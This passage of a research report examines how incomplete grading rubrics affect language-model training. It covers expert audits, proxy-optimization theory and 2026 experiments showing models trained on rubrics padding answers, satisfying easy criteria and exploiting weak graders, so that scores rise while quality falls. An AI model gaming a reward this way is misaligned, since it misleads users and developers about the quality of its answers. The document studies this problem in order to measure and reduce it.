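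The lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to favour length, since a longer memo may cover more exceptions and the rewritten responses may have improved in substance as well as length. But the size of the difference in length didn't seem to matter. The lawyers picked the intended better response in 64.0% of comparisons when the difference was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. This is consistent with using length as a shortcut, though there could be other explanations. Lawyers with 20 or more years' experience picked the intended better response only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The most senior lawyers may have been less swayed by length, or may not have shared the researchers' idea of a better response.

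Another caveat is that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that real answers differ in which issues they treat, and that rubrics capture those differences. Nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers either. Yang and colleagues also tested responses that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. Preferences kept a similar lead (0.58 against 0.45), but GPT-5.4 judged these responses instead of the lawyers.

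Five of the study's rubrics contained 84 criteria, 67 of which concerned at least one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. Yet when the researchers compared responses from different levels criterion by criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The excellent and intermediate responses mostly met and failed the same criteria. The rubrics seem to have covered the subject of the task well but did a poor job of capturing the differences between these responses. How much that matters depends on whether the differences were improvements or just extra words.

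### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Three steps can help find out why a rubric's scores conflict with experts' choices. Suppose two experts, working blind and independently, preferred the same response in each of 200 pairs, but the rubric scored the two responses equally or favored the other response in 70 of those pairs.

| Step | Conflicts left | What the step shows |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 70 | |
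| Experts regrade the responses with the same rubric | 52 | 18 conflicts came from the grader |
| Refit the weights to the experts' verdicts | 40 | 12 came from the weights |
| Read the experts' reasons for the remaining choices | 40 | 21 rest on something no criterion addresses, 7 on a mistaken or loose criterion, 12 on neither |

The experts who regrade should not be the ones who made the choices. They should see one response at a time, because an overall impression can influence the verdicts on individual criteria (a halo effect). Regrading matters most on specialist topics. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* compared model graders with human verdicts and found that the graders did worse on science and mathematics prompts than on general ones (an average AUC of 0.768 against 0.811, where 0.5 is chance).

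For the second step, let *m*<sub>iA</sub> and *m*<sub>iB</sub> be the verdicts on criterion *i* for responses A and B. The auditor looks for the weights that best predict the experts' choices under

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i w_i (m_{iA} - m_{iB})}}$$

If the two responses have identical verdicts, the sum is zero for any weights, and the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. Reweighting therefore can't separate the two responses to the tenant. If the preferred response meets only some of the criteria that the other response meets, and no others, positive weights will always score it lower. An auditor can count both kinds of pair before fitting the weights, and the count is a lower bound on the conflicts that will remain afterward.

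Reliably fitting the weights of a 20-criterion rubric takes far more than 20 response pairs for the rubric's prompt. With only a few pairs per prompt, the auditor can fit one weight for each importance label, such as Gunjal and colleagues' "essential" or "optional", across all the rubrics. Either way, the auditor should count the remaining conflicts on pairs not used for fitting.

Refitting can also hide a missing criterion. If responses that tell the tenant to gather photographs also tend to cite real law, the weight on photographs will rise to make up for the missing criterion on invented law. The conflicts will disappear from the table, but a model trained on the rubric could still learn to mention photographs and invent law. So some of the 12 conflicts attributed to the weights in the second step probably come from missing criteria, and the 21 in the third step probably undercount the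 conflicts that missing criteria cause.

Some of the final 12 conflicts are noise. If experts match the underlying preference 83% of the time, two who agree will both be wrong about 4% of the time, or in 8 of the 200 pairs. The other conflicts may come from taste or from reasons the experts can't express. The reasons experts do give also need checking, since an expert drawn to the longer response may sincerely call it "more thorough". If the experts' choice reverses when the other response is made the longer one, thoroughness was probably not the reason.

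JudgmentBench shows that the reason rubric scores fail to track quality can depend heavily on the grader. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, its average scores for intermediate, good and excellent responses barely differed, at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3 points. Points from the positive criteria rose with quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. When Yang and colleagues dropped the deductions from GPT-5.4's scores, the share of tasks on which the excellent response outscored the intermediate one rose from 37% to 83%. With the lawyers' scores, it rose only from 57% to 63%. An auditor who had only GPT-5.4's totals could have blamed missing criteria for a problem that came largely from the deductions and how the model applied them.

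Hwang and colleagues instead asked experts to rate reports on each of the benchmark's four measures as well as overall. In one round, with 60 pairs, the benchmark's answer recall matched the experts' overall preference in only 25.0% of pairs but matched their ratings of content coverage in 58.3%. In another, where experts wrote the questions themselves, the figures were 25.3% and 60.0%. The content rubrics apparently measured roughly what they were meant to, and the experts' overall choices depended on other things too. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of at least ten percentage points.

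The same study found that experts weigh qualities differently. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and content, while another's depended more on relevance and whether citations supported the claims. Refitted weights average over such differences, so a rubric can conflict with an expert's choice even when its criteria are complete and its weights are the best compromise. If each expert has judged enough pairs, fitting the weights separately for each one would show how common this is.

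### OnlineRubrics

The third step yields reasons that can become new criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes a method, OnlineRubrics, that does something similar automatically during training, with a language model in place of the experts. It gives o3-mini the existing rubric and two responses, one from the model in training and one from an earlier version of it. The language model lists differences between the responses that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. By default, the method repeats this for eight pairs per prompt and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The grader uses these together with the original rubric to score the responses before the next update.

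The researchers give a bound that shows why missing criteria matter for training. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some in the rubric and some missing. Let *g* be the average update that true quality would produce and *ĝ* the one that the rubric produces. Then

$$\lVert g - \hat{g} \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\; \cdot \sum_{i\ \text{missing}} |w_i|$$

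The square root measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. The sum is the total weight of the missing criteria, so the largest possible error in the update shrinks in proportion to that weight as weighted coverage improves. The actual error may be much smaller. For example, a missing criterion that every response meets adds to the sum but causes no error.

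The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with and without the new criteria. On AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares responses with those of a reference system, the win rate was 46.4% with human-written rubrics alone and 55.0% with OnlineRubrics. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark, it rose from 52.4% to 56.5%. Gains were smaller on questions with checkable answers, from 36.2% to 38.1% on graduate-level science and from 79.9% to 80.5% on school mathematics.

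To test whether comparing responses matters, o3-mini was also made to write new criteria after reading one response at a time. The resulting win rates were 48.1% on AlpacaEval and 51.1% on Arena-Hard, both lower than with comparison. On the paper's own expert prompts, however, the win rate was 57.1%, slightly above one version of OnlineRubrics (56.5%) and below the other (61.0%). Comparison therefore seems to help on general prompts, but its benefit on expert prompts is uncertain.

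The criteria reflect what o3-mini identifies as important, with no input from human preferences. Model judges also supplied the win rates, so some of the gain may reflect preferences that language models share. Length is again a concern, because human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 30.0% to 46.4% while the length-corrected rate stayed at about 28%. With OnlineRubrics, the length-corrected rate reached 30.4% or 31.5%, depending on the version.

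One of the paper's examples shows how comparing responses can produce a bad criterion. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion is that limewater turns milky. Two responses meet it, and one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which the researchers treat as a desirable quality that the rubric overlooks. But sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on this difference would reward a false claim. A chemist reading the same pair would probably have caught the mistake.

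### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Some educators doubt that any list of criteria written in advance can cover quality. Universities commonly publish the criteria they will use to mark student work, and Bloxham reports in *Mark My Words* that some make this mandatory. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that this method can distort grades and that using it more carefully won't fix the problem, because the fault is in the method itself.

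Sadler claims that experts who judge complex work can draw on a very large pool of considerations, only a few of which matter for any particular piece. A preset list can hold only a sample of the pool. A rubric for a single prompt needs a much smaller pool than a rubric for all essays. For example, the lawyers' six criteria for the tenant's question are a more complete list than six criteria for legal advice in general would be. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and audits have to measure how much of it remains.

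The next premise is that experts often discover which considerations matter only when they see the work, as with the tenant's risk of a defamation claim. This is a strong objection to fixing criteria in advance, but rubric writers can add criteria after reading responses, as OnlineRubrics does. Nagl suggests a similar safeguard for law exams, so that an unforeseen but defensible answer does not lose marks. The grader would flag such answers for the examiner, who could change the rubric, document the change and regrade every affected script. Such changes meet the objection only for responses that someone has already read, because the next response may still raise something new.

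Sadler also holds that criteria overlap and interact, so the value of the whole isn't the sum of separate marks. For example, naming the small claims court does the tenant little good if the response gives a deadline that has already passed. A list could contain both criteria and still get the total wrong, and adding criteria wouldn't help because the problem is in the scoring formula. An auditor can test for this by checking whether a model that includes interactions between criteria predicts blind preferences better than a weighted sum does. If it does, a rule such as "no credit for later steps if the deadline is wrong" may correct much of the error.

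Sadler concludes from these premises that graders should judge the whole work first. In notes for a keynote, he contrasts analytic judgment, where the grader applies several criteria set in advance, with holistic judgment, where the grader forms an overall view and then explains it. He says the analytic approach has weak theoretical backing and often produces unsound judgments. Having experts state blind preferences and then give reasons comes close to the holistic procedure.

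The conclusion also assumes that experts' overall judgments are sounder than the scores they would replace, and this is the argument's weakest point. Nagl cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grades was 0.58, where 1 means perfect agreement. In a German mock exam marked on an 18-point scale with a model solution but no point scheme, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points. In another German study, a scoring scheme cut the spread from 5.25 points to 2.94. Overall grades also rise with length and legible handwriting.

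Markers who follow a scheme may agree because they all ignore the same things, so agreement doesn't establish validity and these figures don't refute Sadler. But they do mean that when a rubric and an expert's overall judgment conflict, the auditor can't assume that the expert is right. Nagl's case for stated criteria also doesn't depend entirely on accuracy. A student can contest a verdict on a particular criterion but has nothing to contest in a bare preference, and German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade.

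Sadler's premises support the claim that nobody can guarantee a rubric is complete, but they don't show how much a given rubric misses, which could be 5% of what matters or half. The JudgmentBench result doesn't show this either. The lawyers may have recovered the intended order because they recognized persuasive force or strategic judgment that the rubrics had left out, because they found comparing two responses easier than scoring one, or because they favoured the longer response. Yang and colleagues say that their design can't fully separate the first two explanations, and the comparisons with reversed lengths suggest that length explains a substantial part of the result.

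An auditor can keep position from affecting the overall result by showing the two responses in random order, and can detect a preference for length by including some pairs in which the weaker response is the longer one. Yang and colleagues also found that seven surface features, including word count, sentence length and the number of headings, predicted the lawyers' choices with an AUC of 0.67. If surface features predict preferences about as well as the rubric does, the auditor should be wary of treating the remaining disagreements as gaps in the rubric.

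## Why the same coverage rate can mean different exposure to optimization

The audits and preference tests described so far measure a rubric on responses that a model already gives. A developer who uses the rubric as a training reward also needs to know how the responses will change once training favours high scores. Two rubrics can miss the same share of flaws, but training may improve responses with one and worsen them with the other.

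### The argument that an incomplete rubric fails under pressure

The usual argument has four premises:

1. Optimization raises whatever the criteria reward.
2. Some quality that matters falls under no criterion.
3. Raising the covered quality costs some of the uncovered quality, or lets it drift downward.
4. Optimization goes on until this loss exceeds the gain.

If all four hold, training makes responses worse while their scores rise.

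Economists studied the same problem in pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. Let *B*₁ and *B*₂ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. Let *C*₁₂ be how much effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and *C*₂₂ how quickly the unmeasured task gets more costly as the worker does more of it. If measurement is exact and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best rate of pay for the measured task is

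$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Suppose *B*₁ is 1 and *B*₂ is 2. The best rate is 0.5 when *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.25 and zero when that ratio is 0.5. If effort on one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative, and at −0.25 the best rate is 1.5. The case against rewarding the measured task depends on how the two tasks interact, as well as on the other task being unmeasured.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when a fixed wage with no bonus is best. In their example, a customer hiring a home remodelling contractor can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus, any bonus for finishing on time makes things worse. A language model resembles this contractor in that it usually supplies some uncovered quality before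 any rubric rewards it.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more general result. In its model, the world has *L* attributes, each with a lower bound, and a person's utility is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A constraint function, also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, limits which states are feasible. An AI system optimizes a proxy, a continuous and strictly increasing function of fewer than *L* attributes, until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value or, if there is none, grows without limit. If the state converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

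That state may still be a good one. For a guarantee of harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two further conditions:

- For every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. How low depends on *u*, on the proxy and on the attribute.

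Complete optimization then brings utility down to *u* or lower, however low *u* is. If the proxy repeatedly approaches its highest value without settling there, utility repeatedly falls to *u* or below, or comes arbitrarily close to it. Without the compactness condition, the guarantee fails for some *u* and some proxy. The condition holds, for example, when utility and the constraint are each a sum of one term per attribute, the constraint's slopes stay above some positive number, and each attribute's marginal value relative to its marginal cost never rises and tends to zero.

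A rubric that omits something satisfies the theorem's assumption about the proxy, but that does not mean every incomplete rubric is harmful. Real training may stop well short of complete optimization, and an omitted attribute may not be able to get very bad.

### A model with two attributes

Suppose that the quality of a response is *a* + 2*b*, but the rubric measures only *a*. Both attributes are at least zero, and *a*² + *b*² cannot exceed 1, perhaps because the reader's time is limited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a similar limit in an example about a content recommender, where they cap the sum of squares of four attributes at 100.

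The model starts at *a* = *b* = 0.5. We assume that training first improves both attributes equally, since a model that learns to write better answers may also improve in ways the rubric doesn't measure. Once the responses reach the limit, *a* can rise only if *b* falls, and training moves the responses along the limit until *a* = 1.

| | Score (*a*) | *b* | Quality (*a* + 2*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
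| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Both attributes reach the limit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Training continues | 0.90 | 0.44 | 1.77 |
| Quality is back at its starting level | 0.96 | 0.27 | 1.50 |
| Training ends | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The score rises throughout, while quality peaks at 2.12 and ends below its start. Quality falls by 0.5, more than a fifth of its peak, as the score gains its last 0.04. The best feasible response (*a* = 0.45, *b* = 0.89) has a quality of 2.24, but it would score lower on the rubric than the response training started from.

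Peak quality depends on the assumed path. If *b* stays at 0.5 while *a* rises to the limit, quality peaks at 1.87. If *b* instead falls from the start by as much as *a* rises, quality never improves. All three paths end at *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the path matters only if training stops early.

The final loss depends on the starting point. A weaker model that starts at *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2 has a quality of 0.9, so even fully optimizing it against the incomplete rubric raises its quality slightly, to 1.0.

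Even when two rubrics each cover one attribute of two, it matters which attribute they omit. A rubric that covers only *b* would push the model to *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, where quality is 2.0, well above the start. A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explains the difference. An attribute's sensitivity is the extra utility from a little more of it, divided by how much of the limit that uses up. At *a* = *b* = 0.5, the sensitivity of *b* is twice that of *a*. If a proxy includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the optimizer doesn't sacrifice omitted attributes needlessly, then raising the proxy raises utility, at least near the starting state. A rubric writer who can't cover everything should therefore start with the attributes that matter most per unit of the reader's time.

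### Where the premises can fail

Optimization may not improve everything the criteria reward when some criteria are much easier to meet than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training mainly on medical questions, points out that a weighted sum gives a criterion the same credit however hard it is to meet. A correct decision on whether a patient needs urgent care may add no more to the score than a reminder to drink water, which a model can produce very easily. Training may then improve responses mainly on the easy criteria, so it won't necessarily reduce a flaw that the rubric covers.

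A rubric almost always misses some aspects of quality, as Sadler argued about preset criteria, but the omissions may not matter much. If the flaws it misses are all minor, even a large increase in them during training may lower quality less than removing the covered flaws raises it.

The premise that improving covered quality lowers uncovered quality is the weakest of the four. Both can improve together, like the two tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model when effort on one makes the other easier. A model that learns to explain the small claims procedure correctly may also explain it more clearly. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on rubrics lowered scores on separate quality criteria by 28.9 points in medicine but raised them by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers can't explain the rise.

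Uncovered quality may also be unrelated to the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a proxy that equals true quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, true quality always rises with the proxy, by the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

of the proxy's gain. Developers get less than the proxy promises, but they never lose by optimizing further. A similar argument applies to a rubric with gaps. If quality is the score plus an uncovered part unrelated to it, choosing higher-scoring responses leaves the average of the uncovered part unchanged.

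Aspects of quality that a rubric doesn't cover can get worse during training if neglecting them makes a high score easier to reach. For example, the spreadsheet rubric from Hasanbeig and colleagues does not reward formulas over pasted values. If the model gets the totals right more often by pasting them, training will favour pasting.

Whether optimization goes far enough to do harm depends on when the developer stops. Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall of quality in an early experiment with reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, and smaller models learned from its choices. As the researchers optimized responses against a smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they generated *n* responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-*n* sampling), the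 large model's score followed

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants and *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's responses have moved from the original model's. The score peaks at *d* = α/2β. Penalizing divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) estimates how much divergence a reward model can support. If the reward model learned from *M* comparisons and the developer allows a divergence of *K*, the gain in true quality grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. Letting *K* grow faster than log *M* risks over-optimization. A handwritten rubric has no *M*, so this result doesn't give a stopping point for it, and grading more responses with the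 same criteria doesn't fill gaps in the criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that can be computed during training. It compares the probability the model assigns to its own rubric-guided answers when the rubric is in its input and when it isn't. In their runs, the signal peaked close to the point where stronger graders' scores peaked. But those graders used the same rubric, so the signal can keep improving while quality that the rubric omits gets worse.

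### Two rubrics with a 20% uncaught share

Suppose experts audit two rubrics on the same kind of task, reading 100 responses for each. In each audit they list 100 flaws, 20 of which the rubric misses. The first rubric has no criterion against spelling errors, which are occasional and scattered. The second has none against padding, material that the user didn't ask for and doesn't need.

Unlike a spelling error, padding can help a response meet more criteria, because most rubrics consist largely of presence criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria for medical and science prompts and found that presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight. Each extra paragraph is another chance to mention something in the rubric, and it doesn't lower the score if no criterion penalizes padding.

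Suppose training cuts the flaws each rubric catches from 0.8 to 0.2 per response, leaves spelling unchanged, and makes padding much more common.

| | Caught flaws per response | Uncaught flaws per response | Total | Uncaught share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either rubric, before training | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Rubric that misses spelling errors, after training | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Rubric that misses padding, after training | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 82% |

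Training with the first rubric removes more than half of the flaws, while training with the second leaves slightly more flaws than before. The share of flaws the rubric doesn't catch rises in both cases, even though the model only improved in the first, so comparing that share before and after training can mislead. The number of flaws per response is a clearer measure.

The bound from *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* doesn't distinguish between these rubrics either, because it depends on the total weight of the missing criteria, which is the same for both if spelling and padding matter equally. A rubric's exposure to optimization depends on whether an uncovered flaw raises the score, which can't be determined from the share of flaws the rubric misses in ordinary responses.

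*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measures the effect on the score directly. The researchers made one kind of edit at a time to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and recorded how the rubric reward changed on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add correct, relevant material that no criterion asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a specific item from the rubric without analysing it | +7.3 |
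| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend an unwarranted, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

A paraphrase moves the reward by about one point, so the last three changes are too small to mean much. As with the spelling errors, the rubric neither penalizes nor rewards recommending a needless test. This is still a severe flaw, and a model that began recommending such tests for reasons unrelated to the reward would lose no reward. Adding unrequested material resembles padding, and it raises the reward substantially.

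The researchers repeated the edits that added unrequested material in three other fields, and the reward rose by 10.8 points in science, 17.9 in dialogue and 18.9 in writing. In all four fields, the added material also raised the failure rate on a separate redundancy test by 25 to 38 percentage points. The writing rubrics therefore rewarded padding almost as much as the medical ones did, yet writing is the field where training improved quality. An edit test shows which changes raise the reward, but the model may find a better way to raise it during training.

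### Comparing the best of *n* samples with the average

The edit test covers only flaws that someone thought to insert. An auditor can also select responses by score and see which flaws appear in the high-scoring ones. No published study appears to have done this with flaws listed by experts, so what follows is a proposal.

The model gives *n* responses to each prompt, and the grader scores them all with the rubric. Experts then list the flaws in the highest-scoring response and in one drawn at random, without knowing which is which, and the auditor counts the flaws that no criterion penalizes. If *F* is the number of uncaught flaws in a response, the quantity of interest is

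$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}[F \mid \text{highest score of } n] - \mathbb{E}[F]$$

Suppose that scores are normally distributed for each prompt and that the average of *F* changes in a straight line with the score. Then

$$\Delta_n = \rho\,\sigma_F\,e_n$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between the score and the number of uncaught flaws among responses to the same prompt, *σ*<sub>F</sub> is the standard deviation of that number, and *e*<sub>n</sub> is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. If uncaught flaws are unrelated to the score, as with spelling, *ρ* is zero and so is the difference. If they help the score, the difference is positive and grows with *n*. A negative difference would mean that selecting for the score also removes flaws the rubric doesn't mention.

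For the rubric that misses padding, suppose that a fifth of responses are padded, so *σ*<sub>F</sub> is 0.4, and that *ρ* is 0.35.

| *n* | *e*<sub>n</sub> | Padded responses among the highest-scoring | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 34% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 45% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 53% | 3.17 |

The last column uses the formula that Gao and colleagues give for best-of-*n* sampling, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, with natural logarithms.

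The test takes little expert time because experts read only two responses per prompt, however large *n* is. An ordinary audit of 40 prompts already includes the random responses. Reading the highest-scoring ones adds another 24 hours of expert time, and the grader has to score 640 responses if *n* is 16. With 40 prompts, however, the difference of 25 percentage points has a margin of error of about 20 points, and the audit would detect it only about 70% of the time. With *n* = 4, the difference is 14 points and the margin is about as wide, so the test would usually miss it. Comparing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one would double the expected difference under the same assumptions, but a very low-scoring response may be flawed in unusual ways.

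When a rubric has few criteria, responses often tie for the highest score, and the auditor should then choose among the tied responses at random. The auditor should also separately count flaws that a criterion covers but the grader missed, because selecting the highest score favours responses that the grader overrates.

A positive result from best-of-*n* sampling is more informative than a null one, because the method can only pick from what the model already writes. If the untrained model never invents a statute, no value of *n* will show whether training could teach it to. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its original behaviour than best-of-*n* sampling does for the same gain. But the two methods gave similar true scores at the same proxy score, so an auditor should compare them by proxy score. If training is likely to raise the average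 score from 0.5 to 0.9 and the best of 64 samples averages 0.7, the test gives little evidence about what happens between 0.7 and 0.9.

Mild selection by rubric score can look harmless even when reinforcement learning on rubrics is harmful. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one model was trained to imitate answers that were each the best of six by rubric score, and its score on separate medical criteria rose from 54.1 to 66.3. Reinforcement learning on rubrics lowered the same score to 26.0. The imitated answers came from a published dataset, not from the model being trained, so they may have been better for reasons other than the selection.

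A stricter test is to have a model look for gaps in the rubric. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), GPT-4o received a rubric and had to write an answer that satisfied it but was poor in ways the rubric didn't cover. GPT-4o then rated the answer's quality from 0 to 10, and the researchers took a low rating as a sign of an incomplete rubric. This can uncover flaws that ordinary samples never contain. But a model told to write badly may produce flaws that training would never favour. For example, a rubric that misses only spelling errors would do poorly if the model filled its answers with them.

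The best-of-*n* test can be repeated during training, when the model's samples contain flaws that were absent at the start. This could help because, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person can keep utility rising by regularly updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most, provided that the optimizer wastes nothing and moves slowly enough between updates. For a rubric, the uncaught flaws in the latest high-scoring samples would show which criteria to add before training continues.

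## What happens to coverage when models are trained or prompted to satisfy the rubric

In theory, training against an incomplete rubric can improve responses or make them worse, depending on what the rubric omits and how far training goes. Several experiments from 2026 test this in practice by comparing rubric scores with scores from a stronger grader or a different rubric, or with judgments made without any rubric. None of them has experts list the flaws in a trained model's responses, so it takes some work to tell which disagreements come from missing criteria.

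### Separating grader error from gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of model-generated rubrics. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which makes far fewer errors.

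The researchers then made two comparisons. The first keeps the rubric and changes the grader. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the responses on the same criteria, so any difference from the training grader's scores comes from grading. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three reference models rejected:

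$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

Here *N* is 1 if the credit is new, and *J* is 1 if all three models reject it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the new credit late in training was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

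In the second comparison, the same three reference models judged responses with and without the rubric. They compared the trained and untrained models' responses to 500 medical prompts, once by grading with the rubric and once by rating each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. For the run with the strong grader, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, and the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The researchers' count of the 432 prompts without ties gives 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those 432 prompts (70%), the judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric and the untrained model when they didn't.

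| Quality, rated without the rubric | Change after training, 500 medical prompts | Change after training, HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

During training, responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the model improved clearly only on completeness, which the rubrics reward most directly. Presence criteria make up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight and absence criteria 8.6%. The share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, gained the most, from 25.6% met to 60.4%. Criteria that require a specific factual statement make up about half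 of the weight, and the share met rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%.

Missing criteria don't explain all of the damage. Some of these rubrics have a criterion against medically incorrect statements, but such criteria carry only 3.6% of the weight. Responses met them slightly more often after training (39.1%, up from 36.2%), even though the rubric-free judges found the responses less accurate. The cause could be low weight, loose criteria or grading mistakes. The researchers didn't match individual errors to criteria, so the study doesn't show how many of the new errors fell under no criterion.

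The researchers also counted the factual claims in each response at several points in training. For a given prompt, responses that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01). The longer answers seem to contain more errors because they make more claims. An auditor would see this increase by counting errors per response but could miss it by tracking the error rate per claim.

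Overall quality fell much less with the strong grader than with the weak one. The drop was 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. The decline that remains with the strong grader is a rough upper limit on the harm from the rubrics themselves, because the grader's own mistakes may cause part of it.

These results are limited because the judges were language models, not doctors, and their instructions were not neutral. The "rubric-free" prompt named conciseness as a quality to rate and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. This makes the prompt a general rubric, one that emphasizes what the training rubrics neglect. Doctors might care more about completeness.

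The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, where the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of the 718 prompts without ties. A likely explanation is that the trained model's habits did less damage on these prompts, where its responses grew 1.7 times longer instead of 2.8. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on absence criteria, but this can't explain why the rubric-free ratings fell less, because neither the training nor the rubric-free judges used those rubrics.

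The researchers tested larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, only for grader error. They ran each configuration once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The link between presence criteria and worse responses is only a correlation. The researchers suggest testing it directly by adding absence criteria to the same rubrics and training again.

### Missing criteria or the way criteria are added up

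*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains the same pattern differently. The researchers argue that the weighted sum is at fault, because it lets a model make up for missing the important decision by meeting several easy criteria. They trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on RubricHub's medical prompts and scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. One set is specific to each prompt. The researchers call the score on this set "rubric coverage", but it measures how much of a rubric the responses satisfy, as ResearcherBench's "coverage score" does. The other set consists of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as not burying an emergency referral in a long text.

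Training raised the first score and lowered the second. The researchers then changed one part of the reward at a time and averaged the results over three runs.

| Reward used in training | Physicians' shared criteria | Prompt-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
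| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if the whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups rewritten, with a failure clause in each (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without the failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |

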